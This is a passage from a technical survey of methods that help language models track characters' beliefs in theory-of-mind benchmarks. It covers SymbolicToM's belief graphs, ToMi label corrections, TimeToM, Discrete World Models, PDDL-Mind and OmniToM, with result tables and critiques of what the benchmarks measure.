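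The program stores only lists of exactly m names. It lengthens a shorter list by repeating the last name, on the assumption that what Bob thinks Bob believes is what Bob believes. With m = 2, B(Bob) is therefore the same graph as B(Bob, Bob).

In each graph, the nodes are characters, objects, containers and rooms, and the edges are relations such as "celery is in basket". Each edge is stored with the story sentence it came from. A global graph, G, has the same form and records the facts, but only those that someone could observe. A spoken remark would go into the graphs of those who heard it, but the experiments never used this feature because ToMi contains no speech.

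### How a sentence changes the graphs

For each new sentence, the program first updates G:

1. **Find contradictions.** Natural-language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained for this task compares the new sentence with every edge in G. "Bob moves the celery to the box" contradicts "celery is in basket", so the program marks that edge as outdated.
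2. **Derive the resulting state.** The sentence describes an action, but the graph stores states. The program asks a language model such as GPT-3 what is true after the action, and the model replies that the celery is in the box.
3. **Extract triples.** A separate tool turns this reply into a triple of two entities and a relation, here celery, box and "is in". The program adds any nodes and edges that are missing. It stores only positive relations, so no edge records that the celery is not in the basket.
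4. **Find the witnesses.** A connected component is a set of nodes that all link to one another through some path of edges. The program counts as witnesses all characters in the same component as the new edge.
5. **Delete the outdated edges.**

The program deletes old edges last because they help to identify the witnesses. A new container's room may not yet be known, but until the program deletes "celery is in basket", the celery connects the new container to the basket, the room and the people there.

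The program then updates a belief graph only if every person in that graph's list is a witness. It repeats the steps for contradictions and triples, and also copies every edge of the witness's component in G into the belief graph, so a person who walks into a room learns what is there. Finally, the program removes any edge that the component no longer contains, since that edge represents an outdated belief.

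### The celery story, graph by graph

With two characters and m = 2, there are four belief graphs. The opening sentence links Alice, Bob, the basket and the box to the room, so both people are witnesses and all four graphs get the same edges. When Alice puts the celery in the basket, all four graphs get that edge too. When she leaves, she is still linked to the room while the program looks for witnesses, so all four graphs also record her departure.

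Then Bob moves the celery. The new edge in G belongs to a component that contains the box, the basket, the room and Bob, but not Alice. Bob is the only witness, so (Bob, Bob) is the only list made up entirely of witnesses. The program updates the graph for that list and leaves the other three unchanged.

| Graph | What it represents | Where the celery is |
|---|---|---|
| G | the facts | box |
| B(Bob, Bob) | what Bob believes | box |
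| B(Bob, Alice) | what Bob thinks Alice believes | basket |
| B(Alice, Alice) | what Alice believes | basket |
| B(Alice, Bob) | what Alice thinks Bob believes | basket |

To answer a question, the program lists the characters in the order the question names them, retrieves the graph for that list, and rewrites the question as a plain one about the world. "Where will Bob search for the celery?" names only Bob, so the program retrieves B(Bob, Bob) and asks "Where is the celery?" The answer is the box. "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery when she returns?" names Bob and then Alice, so the program retrieves B(Bob, Alice) and asks the same plain question. The answer is now the basket. In May 2023, ChatGPT and a version of GPT-3 answered "box" when Sclar and colleagues gave them the whole story and the original second-order question.

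The program gives the language model the sentences attached to the graph's edges, in their original wording and order, rather than the graph itself. The graph acts as a filter, like SimToM's first prompt, but it can also filter for what one person thinks another person knows. The program can shorten the text further by keeping only edges that touch something the question mentions.

The number of graphs grows exponentially with depth m. Each of the m places in a list can hold any of n characters, so there are n^m lists. Five characters need 25 graphs at m = 2, 125 at m = 3 and 625 at m = 4. Sclar and colleagues consider this acceptable because m stays small in practice. ToMi stops at second-order beliefs, and psychologists give third-order tests to teenagers and adults. If memory ran short, the program could read the questions first and build only the graphs they require. Two graphs would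 be enough for the two celery questions.

### Errors in ToMi's labels and wording

Before testing SymbolicToM, Sclar and colleagues had to correct the ToMi benchmark, because some of its second-order questions came with wrong answers. Arodi and Cheung (*Textual Time Travel*, 2021) had discovered this while checking the mistakes of their own model, a small neural network trained on ToMi.

In one ToMi story, a melon is in a blue bathtub. Noah leaves the pantry, Aria moves the melon to a red drawer, and Noah then enters the kitchen. The test question is "Where does Noah think Aria searches for the melon?" Noah missed the move, so the correct answer is the bathtub, but ToMi's label was the drawer. Arodi and Cheung traced such errors to the code that generates the stories, which failed to update its record of beliefs when a character left before the move or entered a different room.

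These wrong labels count an unaided model's typical mistake, answering with the object's real location, as correct. Sap and colleagues generated 5,994 story-question pairs for training and another 5,994 for development. They removed 13–14% of each set for having this kind of wrong label, which left 5,190 and 5,170 pairs.

ToMi's wording also caused trouble, because the stories often don't say which room a container is in. In one example, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, and an object is in the basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. When the question is where Ethan now thinks the object is, ToMi's labeled answer is "basket", whichever container Oliver uses. Sclar and colleagues tried this story with 20 people. When Oliver moved a hat to a box, 80% gave ToMi's answer. When he moved an apple to a pantry, only 20% did, probably because a pantry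 is usually near a kitchen, where Ethan had gone.

Sclar and colleagues corrected the labels and had a program add a sentence after each placement or move, such as "The basket is in the front yard." The added sentences make the stories clearer for any reader, and they help SymbolicToM specifically by supplying the edge that connects a container to the people in the room. Wilf and colleagues used a version of ToMi with similar corrections for SimToM.

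### Results on ToMi

SymbolicToM raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, by 38 points to 92%. The table shows the accuracy of six of the nine models without and with SymbolicToM, on 100 questions of each type.

| Model | First-order, true belief | First-order, false belief | Second-order, true belief | Second-order, false belief | Object's real location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
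| GPT-3 Davinci | 75 → 96% | 25 → 96% | 14 → 93% | 26 → 90% | 86 → 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 97% | 66 → 95% | 2 → 99% | 9 → 87% | 100 → 98% |
| GPT-4 | 83 → 98% | 73 → 94% | 36 → 98% | 64 → 89% | 100 → 94% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 97 → 98% | 18 → 80% | 68 → 98% | 56 → 78% | 97 → 73% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 84 → 98% | 67 → 95% | 76 → 100% | 39 → 90% | 63 → 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 60 → 82% | 67 → 86% | 53 → 70% | 77 → 62% | 48 → 87% |

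Accuracy rose on both true-belief and false-belief questions, so a preference for the object's old location cannot explain the improvement. Such a preference may explain part of SimToM's gain.

The optional last filter, which drops whatever the question does not mention, explains some of the weaker results. LLaMA-13B lost 15 points on second-order false beliefs with the filter but reached 96% without it. GPT-4 scored at least 98% on every question type when Sclar and colleagues turned the filter off. On average, the filter still helped several models, including LLaMA-7B and Flan-T5-XXL.

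The two Flan-T5 models did worse on the object's real location, the simplest question in the set. Flan-T5-XXL tended to name a room when the shortened story mentioned only one container, but ToMi accepts only containers as answers. Flan-T5-XL had trouble with the wording "Where is the celery really?" and scored 96% when Sclar and colleagues removed "really".

### Stories with a different structure

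ToMi's stories use six kinds of sentence in a limited number of orders, which a trained model could learn. To check for this, Sclar and colleagues wrote three new sets of 100 stories from the same kinds of sentence. They ran each set only once, after they finished developing SymbolicToM.

- **Two rooms.** Two false-belief episodes follow each other, with the same two people but different objects and containers.
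- **Three characters.** One person leaves before the object moves. The person who moved it then leaves as well, and a third, who saw that move, puts the object somewhere else with nobody watching.
- **Four containers.** One person moves the object and leaves just after another comes in. The newcomer then moves it twice more.

For comparison, they fine-tuned Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, on 6,000 ToMi examples. They also trained Arodi and Cheung's model, Textual Time Travel. The first column gives each trained model's average on ToMi itself.

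| System | ToMi | Two rooms | Three characters | Four containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | 98.5% | 51% | 68% | 32% |
| Textual Time Travel, trained | 92.3% | 49% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4, without → with SymbolicToM | | 58 → 100% | 62 → 100% | 97 → 100% |
| GPT-3.5, without → with SymbolicToM | | 1 → 100% | 0 → 100% | 48 → 99% |
| GPT-3 Davinci, without → with SymbolicToM | | 20 → 92% | 25 → 91% | 39 → 90% |
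| Flan-T5-XL, without → with SymbolicToM | | 86 → 76% | 51 → 96% | 68 → 100% |

After fine-tuning, GPT-3 Curie answered ToMi's questions almost perfectly, but it no longer did so when the order of events changed. Unaided models can be just as sensitive to a story's structure. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and the reasoning model R1 answered perfectly when a generated story followed the five events of the Sally-Anne test exactly, but did far worse on random stories of the same length.

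GPT-3.5's gains of 99 points are misleading. Without SymbolicToM, it scored 1% and 0% because it replied that the text did not contain enough information to say where one person thinks another will search. SymbolicToM replaces that question with "Where is the celery?", which GPT-3.5 answered. GPT-4's gains of about 40 points on the first two sets are better evidence that the method improves belief tracking. Flan-T5-XL lost 10 points on the two-room stories. The optional filter may partly explain this loss, since it also lowered the model's ToMi average by about 5 points.

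Sclar and colleagues also asked third-order questions about the three-character stories, such as where one person thinks that a second thinks that the first will search. SymbolicToM raised GPT-4's accuracy on these questions from 26% to 100%, even though it kept graphs only up to second order. The researchers suggest that these graphs already hide the parts of the story that need to be hidden.

These questions are easier than they sound, because six of the eight for each story involve the person who left first, and the answer to all six is the object's original container. A system that always named that container would score 75%, about the same as the fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie (76%). GPT-4 with SymbolicToM also answered the other two questions correctly, for a perfect score, but this score is weak evidence about third-order reasoning in general.

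### Stories in different words

For another test, Sclar and colleagues had GPT-3 reword ToMi's sentences and removed the incorrect versions by hand. In the reworded stories, characters tiptoe or slither into rooms and stow, shove or hide objects instead of moving them. Textual Time Travel's average fell by 54 points. The fine-tuned GPT-3 Curie fell by 40 points on false-belief questions but largely kept its accuracy on the others.

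Models using SymbolicToM also did significantly worse on the new sentences than on the original ones, although they still answered belief questions much better than they did without it. The inference model more often misidentified which edges a sentence contradicted, so the program deleted the wrong edges or kept outdated ones, and the extraction tool produced more faulty triples.

A single mistake of this kind can change the final answer. In one rewording of leaving a room, a person "took off from" it. If the inference model fails to detect that this contradicts "Alice is in the room", Alice stays connected to the room. When Bob moves the celery, the program then counts her as a witness and adds the new location to her graph. None of the sentences given to the language model would reveal the error.

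Results also depended on which model derived the resulting state. Flan-T5 handled the plain sentences but did poorly on florid ones, so the main experiments used GPT-3 for this step. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had even better false-belief scores on the reworded stories when each did the step itself. Sclar and colleagues expect stronger models to remove much of the problem if they also do the inference and extraction steps. They did not test this in 2023 because of the cost.

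### Where the assumptions fail

SymbolicToM treats the order of sentences in a story as the order of events. If a story mentions only at the end that Bob had moved the celery before Alice left, the program treats the move as a new event that Alice missed. The program also relies on ToMi's fixed question format to pick out the names and rewrite the question. This dependence looks easier to remove than the one on sentence order, because GPT-3 could rewrite questions correctly after seeing one example.

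The rule for finding witnesses is a more serious restriction. It treats everyone in a place as a witness to everything that happens there, which Sclar and colleagues admit would fail for someone described only as being in the USA. It also misses people who watch from elsewhere. If Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the ball, the program treats her as having missed the move because she is not connected to the room.

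SymbolicToM also has trouble with closed containers. Arodi and Cheung explain that in ToMi, a person who re-enters the room knows where the object is now. SymbolicToM's step for passing on knowledge has the same effect. In the classic test, Sally comes back into the room and still looks in the basket, because she cannot see the ball inside the box. If the story includes her return, the procedure as Sclar and colleagues describe it would copy "ball is in box" into her graph and give the wrong answer. The celery story avoids this only because it ends before Alice comes back. SymbolicToM would probably fail on Ullman's story about Sam and the mislabelled bag for the same reason, since the edges connect Sam to the bag and the bag to the popcorn.

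### Whether the program contains the benchmark's rules

SymbolicToM may do well on ToMi because its design includes the rules that determine ToMi's right answers. SimToM's prompt for ToMi included one of these rules, that people know only what happens in the room they are in, and SymbolicToM identifies witnesses in almost the same way. According to Arodi and Cheung, ToMi's generator keeps one record of the facts and another of direct and indirect beliefs, much like SymbolicToM's global graph and belief graphs. A high score may therefore show mainly that SymbolicToM has reconstructed the generator's records from the text.

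Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019) had anticipated something like this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. They built ToMi because a few simple rules could solve its predecessor perfectly. One rule for first-order questions was to name the object's location before the last time anyone left. The rules ignored who had left. On ToMi, the rules answered 77.5% of individual questions correctly, but got every question right for only 36.5% of stories. Le and colleagues added in a footnote that more elaborate rules could solve ToMi if they took the characters into account.

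Arodi and Cheung used similar rules in 2021. One version of their model assumes that people perceive only what is in their current location, trust the latest information they have, and expect others to do the same. For a first-order question, it uses the neural network's stored memory from the moment the person last left the room. For a second-order question, it uses the memory from the earlier of the two people's exits. This version scored 93% overall and 94% on false-belief questions.

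Sclar and colleagues point to their results on altered stories. Systems trained on ToMi failed when the order of events changed, while most models kept high accuracy with SymbolicToM. They also consider some of SymbolicToM's built-in assumptions an advantage, such as that an object stays where it is until something moves it.

This is good evidence against the objection that SymbolicToM depends on ToMi's story templates. It does not show whether the method depends on ToMi's rules, because the altered stories follow the same rules about rooms and witnesses, and the reworded stories change only the language. Yi and colleagues later extended the objection about rules to newer benchmarks, which they say encode the same few procedures for tracking states.

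Other researchers have since tried belief graphs and trackers without SymbolicToM's fixed procedure. Saxena and colleagues reduced the method to two prompts, one to write a belief tracker and one to answer from it, while *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that learns from people's observed actions how beliefs interact. Testing SymbolicToM's own rules would require stories in which people in the room miss an event or people outside find out about it. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that refining the witness rule would require new datasets with many more kinds of interaction.

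## Written and executed records of events, 2024 to 2026

SymbolicToM relied on separate tools that made mistakes when a story used unfamiliar words, and its rules suited one benchmark. Since 2024, researchers have kept the explicit record of events but let language models write more of it, as a timeline, a running description or a list of where everyone is. In PDDL-Mind (2026), the model translates the story into a list of actions and a program carries them out.

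### TimeToM: who was there when

TimeToM prompts the model to number the sentences of a story as time points. The model then writes a chain of beliefs for each character, containing only what that character was aware of. For a question about a character's belief about the world, TimeToM shortens the chain to facts about objects. For a question about what one character thinks another believes, it also keeps characters' arrivals and departures, because these cause beliefs to diverge.

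Nested questions get an extra step, the belief solver. In the example that *TimeToM* works through, some celery is in a basket at t2, in a box at t4 and on a table at t7. John is there the whole time, and Bob leaves at t5. To find out where John thinks Bob will look, the solver takes the times that both men perceived:

T(John) ∩ T(Bob) = {t1, t2, t3, t4, t5}

It then asks the simpler question of where Bob looks for the celery, considering only that period. The answer is the box. The model receives this reasoning as feedback and can revise its first answer. The feedback raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions from 79% to 95%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy rose only from 65% to 72%, because its belief chains contained more errors and the shared periods computed from them were often wrong.

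Across all ToMi questions, GPT-4 scored 66.5% unaided, 87.8% with SimToM and 96% with TimeToM. On FANToM's belief questions, its score rose from 76.2% to 93%. GPT-4 already scored 97.5% on BigToM unaided, which left little room for improvement.

The belief solver has a weakness that these benchmarks don't expose. It computes the same shared period for what John thinks about Bob and for what Bob thinks about John, which works only if people who perceive the same event also notice each other. If Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the ball into the box, both perceive the move, so the solver would output that Anne expects Sally to look in the box, even though Anne doesn't know that Sally saw the move.

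### Discrete World Models: a description after every few sentences

Huang, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models*, proposed a simpler kind of record. Their method, Discrete World Models, splits a story into one to five chunks. After each chunk, the model writes a short description of what each character knows about the surroundings and about the others. These descriptions stay in the prompt, and the question comes at the end. In one ToMi story, Benjamin is in the room when Isabella moves some pajamas from a bottle to a drawer. GPT-4 wrongly reasoned that he had already left when prompted with chain of thought, but correctly recorded that he knew about the move when prompted with Discrete World Models.

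The best score on FANToM was 57.9% with this method and 40.3% with chain of thought. On Adv-CSFB, a set of altered false-belief stories, the scores were 83.6% and 70.9%. The method brought no gain on ToMi, and it did worse than chain of thought on SocialIQa (69.1% against 73.6%), whose items are a sentence or two long.

To explain why some benchmarks are harder than others, Huang and colleagues count the changes of state that a reader has to keep track of. For a question about one object, or about one person's belief, the complexity is

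T(relevant) + τ · T(irrelevant)

where each T counts changes and τ, set between 0.05 and 0.2, gives less weight to changes that don't affect the answer. They labelled 50 problems from each benchmark by hand. ToMi averaged 2.62 relevant and 4.27 irrelevant changes, and FANToM averaged 2.44 and 59.42. With τ = 0.1, that gives a complexity of about 3.0 for ToMi and 8.4 for FANToM. FANToM has slightly fewer relevant changes than ToMi, so its higher complexity comes from the amount of talk that has no bearing on the question. Huang and colleagues report that such irrelevant changes only partly influenced the models' performance. Error rates did rise with overall complexity, although a comparison of five benchmarks is a small basis for a general rule.

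The count also roughly predicted how many chunks worked best for GPT-3.5-Turbo, such as three for ToMi. But someone has to know that number in advance. When Huang and colleagues let a model choose the splits, it split after every sentence and its descriptions became less accurate.

GPT-3.5-Instruct, an OpenAI model, could complete 52% of a sample of ToMi items and 35% of a sample of FANToM items word for word. This had no clear effect on the comparison between methods, but scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect memorization.

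### EnigmaToM and S³AP

*EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) moved part of the record back into a separate tool, a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) fine-tuned on 25,600 human-annotated changes of state from how-to articles to output the condition or location of something after an event. EnigmaToM uses these outputs to add details that the story leaves out and to determine which events each character could observe. For a nested question, it removes the events that the first character missed, then those that the second missed, and the base model answers from what remains.

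This requires one graph for the story and one for each character, however deeply the question is nested. With five characters and questions up to fourth order, Xu and colleagues' formula gives SymbolicToM up to 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 = 205 belief graphs, while EnigmaToM needs six. (The figure of 625 for SymbolicToM in the previous section also counts lists that repeat a name.) But the events left after both removals are again the ones that both people observed, so EnigmaToM would make TimeToM's mistake about Sally at the window.

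A variant of EnigmaToM prompts the base model itself to supply the changes of state. It improved ToMi scores for five of the six open models tested, and Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 74.1% to 86.5%.

S³AP, introduced in *Social World Models* by Zhou and colleagues (2026), is a format for rewriting a narrative as a structured record of people and their actions, observations and mental states. According to Yi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 69.2% on MMToM-QA and 49.1% on FANToM when OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote the record. In Yi and colleagues' own runs, GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 61.4% and 45.3%. The gain seems modest, but the figures come from different papers.

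### The same methods in another team's hands

Xu and colleagues also tested several earlier methods on ToMi, using the same answer format for each. The table shows accuracy for three of the seven models they tested.

| Method | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 71.5% | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| Chain of thought | 53.7% | 76.7% | 76.9% |
| SimToM | 68.4% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| TimeToM | 58.7% | 86.5% | 72.3% |
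| Discrete World Models | 70.7% | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| PercepToM | 74.9% | 80.9% | 79.0% |

In its original paper, TimeToM raised GPT-4's score by almost 30 points. Here it raised Qwen2.5 72B's score by 15 points but lowered the scores of the other six models. SimToM and Discrete World Models also helped only Qwen2.5 72B.

Several things could explain the difference. No official code for TimeToM or PercepToM was available, so Xu and colleagues rebuilt both from the published prompts and may have missed details. Their samples averaged 114 questions, and many of the differences are only a few points. GPT-4o also started with a higher score than the older GPT-4. Even so, a method that raises one model's score by 15 points and lowers another's by 13 needs testing on the model at hand before anyone relies on it.

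### PDDL-Mind: carrying out the story

In all of these methods, a language model still predicts how one state of the world leads to the next. PDDL-Mind uses an ordinary program for this instead. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a format from 1998 for describing which actions are possible and what each one changes. Yi and colleagues wrote a single PDDL file, the domain file, and used it for every story in three benchmarks.

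The file has four types of thing: agents, locations, objects and utterances. Its predicates are the facts that can hold in a state. They cover where an agent is (`at`), what is in a container or place (`in`), whether a container is open (`is-open`), whether it is a location (`is-loc`) and what an agent is holding (`holding`). Three more predicates record what an agent has `seen`, `said` and `heard`. The table lists the actions.

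| Action | What must already hold | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| move | the agent is at the starting place | the agent sees the objects at the destination |
| open | the agent and the container are in the same place | the container is open and the agent sees what is in it |
| close | the same, and the container is open | the container is closed |
| grab | the agent is where the object is and does not hold it | the agent holds the object and has seen it |
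| drop | the agent holds the object | the object is in that place |
| tell | nothing | the agent has said the utterance |
| hear | the agent is at the place of the conversation | the agent has heard the utterance |

The paper's main text lists "ask" among the seven actions, but the published file has "hear" instead. A small custom simulator handles effects that are awkward to write in PDDL, such as making everyone present hear a remark. It presumably also updates an agent's location after a move, since the file doesn't list that effect.

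For each question, PDDL-Mind calls the language model three times:

1. The model reads the description of the setting and writes the initial state.
2. The model translates the story into a list of actions, a1, a2 and so on.
3. The model receives the finished state trace, the step-by-step list of world states, and answers the question with chain of thought.

The program runs between the second and third calls. It starts from the initial state s0 and takes the actions in order. If the preconditions of action a_i hold in state s_(i−1), the program applies the action's effects to get s_i. Otherwise, it leaves the state unchanged.

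Take a short conversation adapted from FANToM. Gianna, Sara and Javier are talking about pets when Gianna leaves to change her clothes. Javier says that training his dog Bruno was hard. Sara says that she taught her cat Snowflake some tricks. Then Gianna comes back. PDDL-Mind treats the conversation as a location, so the trace would look like this:

| Action | In the conversation afterwards | Gianna has heard | Sara and Javier have said or heard |
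|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna moves out of the conversation | Sara, Javier | nothing | nothing |
| Javier tells the remark about Bruno | Sara, Javier | nothing | Bruno |
| Sara tells the remark about Snowflake | Sara, Javier | nothing | Bruno, Snowflake |
| Gianna moves back into the conversation | all three | nothing | Bruno, Snowflake |

The third column shows whether Gianna knows who has trained a pet. If the model had mistakenly listed Gianna as hearing Javier's remark, the program would have skipped that action, because "hear" requires her to be in the conversation. In Discrete World Models, the same mistake would stay in the model's description and could affect everything after it. But the program can't correct a mistake that its rules allow. If the model overlooks Gianna's departure, the trace will show her hearing both remarks.

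PDDL-Mind's rules also handle closed containers better than SymbolicToM's. A person who walks into a room sees what is in the room but not what is inside a closed box, so Sally can come back and still be wrong about the ball. But "grab" and "drop" record only what the person doing the action sees. If Sally stays in the room, the published file has no rule that lets her see Anne move the ball.

### What PDDL-Mind gained

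The table gives Yi and colleagues' results, along with human scores. They drew 50 examples from each question sub-category, excluding those they had used to design the domain file and prompts. Two of the GPT-4o rows are ablations, which remove one part of the method. In "Without verification", the model receives the translated actions but no states computed by the program. In "Without a given domain", the model writes its own domain file after seeing one benchmark example.

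| Model and method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 61.4% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o, Discrete World Models | 36.0% | 63.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o, PDDL-Mind without a given domain | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o, PDDL-Mind without verification | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o, full PDDL-Mind | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% or 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, chain of thought | 69.4% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
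| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Discrete World Models | 66.6% | 86.1% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full PDDL-Mind | 90.9% | 88.6% | 79.3% |
| Humans | 82.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |

The paper gives GPT-4o's FANToM score as 80.0% in its main results but 78.5% in its comparison of models, which assigns 80.0% to Kimi-K2-Instruct. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong row. The comparison also lists GPT-4o's scores on two kinds of FANToM question, 72.9% and 76.6%. Both are below the supposed average of 78.5%, so these columns can't all use the same scoring. Either overall score is a gain of more than 30 points over chain of thought.

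PDDL-Mind made three model calls, compared with four for Discrete World Models, and scored higher in all six comparisons in the table. Its smallest lead was 2.5 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MuMA-ToM. Free-form descriptions worked much better for conversations than for MMToM-QA's long sequences of household actions, where they lowered GPT-4o's score by 25 points.

In ablations, translating the story into actions, without a program to run them, raised GPT-4o's scores by 16 points on MMToM-QA, 38 on MuMA-ToM and 29 on FANToM. Running the actions added another 11, 9 and 4 or 5 points, respectively. Running them requires no further model calls, as Yi and colleagues stress, but translation produced the larger gain on every benchmark.

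Much of PDDL-Mind's gain on MMToM-QA came from questions about goals, which ask what a person is trying to get. GPT-4o's score on these questions rose from 43.5% to 85.7%, while its score on belief questions rose from 85.3% with chain of thought to 91.0% with PDDL-Mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 51.5% to 89.0% on goal questions, but its belief score went from 93.3% to 92.7%. MuMA-ToM provides better evidence that PDDL-Mind helps with belief tracking, because GPT-4o's score on its belief questions rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

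### Forty remaining errors

Yi and colleagues read through 40 questions that GPT-4o got wrong with the full method, 20 from MMToM-QA and 20 from MuMA-ToM. In 13 cases, the trace was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the trace was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

In one failure of the first kind, David opens and closes a kitchen cabinet and is about to open another. The model had declared the first cabinet to be a location, like a room. Under the rules, David therefore could not open it from the kitchen, so the program skipped that action and the trace did not record what he had seen inside.

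In an example of the second kind, Karen opens and closes the fridge, then the microwave. The program correctly recorded that she had seen a bag of chips in the microwave. Asked whether she was more likely to be looking for chips or a remote control, GPT-4o wrote that she had left the chips where they were and might want something else, but it still chose the chips because nothing she had touched was connected with a remote control.

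The full method got about 12% of questions wrong on these two benchmarks. Yi and colleagues estimate that if two thirds of those errors are failures of reasoning, GPT-4o would still get about 8% of questions wrong even with perfect translation and tracking. The two-thirds figure is based on only forty cases, so the true share of reasoning errors could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

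### Do the benchmarks test belief reasoning?

A model can fail a belief question because it misreads the events, loses track of the state as events accumulate, or draws the wrong conclusion from a correct record. Yi and colleagues conclude that failures on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and FANToM mostly have the first two causes. The October 2026 revision of their April paper, retitled *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, presents PDDL-Mind mainly as a diagnostic tool. They recommend that anyone building a new benchmark run PDDL-Mind on it first. If the method solves most of the questions, the benchmark probably tests translation and tracking, and the questions it fails are the ones to study for errors in belief reasoning.

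A count of the verbs in MMToM-QA supports this. Of the 24 verbs, 17 mean the same as one of three PDDL actions, and the rest can be ignored without changing the outcome. For example, striding to the fridge and walking to it lead to the same state. A system that has worked out the rules for these three actions can follow any story in the set, however it is worded.

Because researchers wrote the rules by hand, they may have supplied part of the answer. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may reflect a good match between their file and the benchmarks rather than a general improvement in theory of mind. Their ablation gives some idea of the size of this effect. When GPT-4o wrote its own domain file from a single example, it kept about half of the total gain over chain of thought on MMToM-QA, about 80% on MuMA-ToM and about 70% on FANToM. The hand-written file therefore helps, but it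 isn't the main source of improvement on MuMA-ToM or FANToM. Yi and colleagues suspect that one example was enough because the stories within each benchmark are so alike, which fits their criticism of the benchmarks. This similarity is also a reason to doubt that the method would do as well on more varied stories.

A harder problem is deciding where state tracking ends and belief reasoning begins. Much of the disagreement is about this, since nobody disputes the scores. Besides tracking where objects are, the domain file includes rules about who knows what. People see what is in a container when they open it and hear only what others say in their presence. Jung and colleagues treat working out who perceived each event as one of the two inferences that make up belief tracking. On their definition, PDDL-Mind shows that GPT-4o is poor at one half of belief tracking and that a program can do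 that half for it, whereas on Yi and colleagues' definition, the same result shows that the benchmarks hardly test belief reasoning.

The diagnosis also assumes that an error was a tracking error if it disappears once the model has the trace, but the trace may also make the remaining inference easier. In Karen's case, the trace lists everything she has seen, and this list comes directly before the question. A model might draw the wrong conclusion from the original story and the right one from the list, even if it followed the events correctly both times.

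Yi and colleagues also use the argument about rules against Huang and colleagues' measure of complexity. They argue that the number of states in a task depends on the observer's concepts. A person who looks at a Picasso portrait sees a face, whereas an alien that had never seen a face would have to track many separate lines and curves. A benchmark can be solved by tracking states only if the vocabulary and the rules for updating states are fixed first. Yi and colleagues propose two ways to make these harder to fix in advance. The same verb could follow different rules in different stories, as "move" does in chess and in a kitchen, or the answer could depend on facts that no file can list in full, such as the norms of a profession. BigToM already draws on such knowledge, but GPT-4o scores 82% on it, so that alone may not make a benchmark hard.

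### When models must write out everyone's beliefs

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write down who knows what in a story, which should be hard for them if they have trouble working it out. It uses 895 short stories from ToMBench, with 22,343 reference statements of fact or belief. A model first extracts the relevant facts from a story and what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a second stage, it receives the reference statements and labels each one in seven ways, including whether a belief is true, whether the person acquired it by perception or inference, and whether it is private, shared or public.

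The first stage uses an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of the model's statements that match a reference) with recall R (the share of references that the model covers):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model writes 20 statements, 12 of which match, and covers 14 of 25 references, its precision is 60%, its recall is 56% and its F1 is about 58%. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 61.6%. Most of the larger open models scored between 47% and 58%, and Llama-3.1 8B scored 37.2%. Models extracted plain facts about what happened more reliably than what each person believed about it.

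Models did better at labelling, with a top overall score of 86%. One of the weakest categories was who has access to a piece of information, where scores ranged from 56% to 75%. Most models did worse when the right label was "shared". PDDL-Mind's program computes this kind of access from people's locations, which may help explain why using a program improved scores so much.

The extraction scores are approximate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference statements after scoring 72.9% against human annotations of 21 other stories, so the references are imperfect. GPT-5 decided whether two statements matched and agreed with human judges 88% of the time. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama-3.3 70B, which agreed with people less often, F1 scores rose by 14 to 19 points. The models' ranking stayed nearly the same, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for judging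 how much any of them gets right. A model can also lose points for writing down correct beliefs that the references don't include.

Models that extracted beliefs well did not always answer questions well. Gemma-3 27B came second in extraction but last of nine models on ToMBench's multiple-choice questions about the same stories, at 54%. Conversely, some models answered every question about a story correctly but recorded a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away. PDDL-Mind's precondition for "hear" would catch that error in a conversation, if the model had recorded the character leaving.

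## Weighing several hypotheses about a mind, 2025 and 2026

The methods above build one record of what a person knows, mainly from what that person saw and heard. A person's behaviour is also evidence of what they believe. If Karen wants chips and walks straight to the fridge, she probably thinks the chips are there, even if the story never mentions what she has seen. In 2025, several teams began building systems that treat a person's belief as hidden, keep several hypotheses about it, and give more weight to those that best explain what the person does.

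### Bayes' rule for a hidden belief

Cognitive scientists call this approach Bayesian inverse planning. Planning leads from beliefs and goals to actions, and inverse planning reasons back from actions to the beliefs and goals behind them. Suppose a person with goal g and earlier belief b′ perceives o and then takes action a. The probability that the person now holds belief b is

P(b | o, a) ∝ P(a | b, g) · P(b | o, b′)

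The last factor is the probability of b given what the person perceived. The factor before it, the likelihood, is the probability of the action if the person held b. The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If the goal or the earlier belief is unknown, the calculation sums over the possibilities.

Suppose Karen wants chips, thinks they are in either the fridge or the microwave, and opens the fridge.

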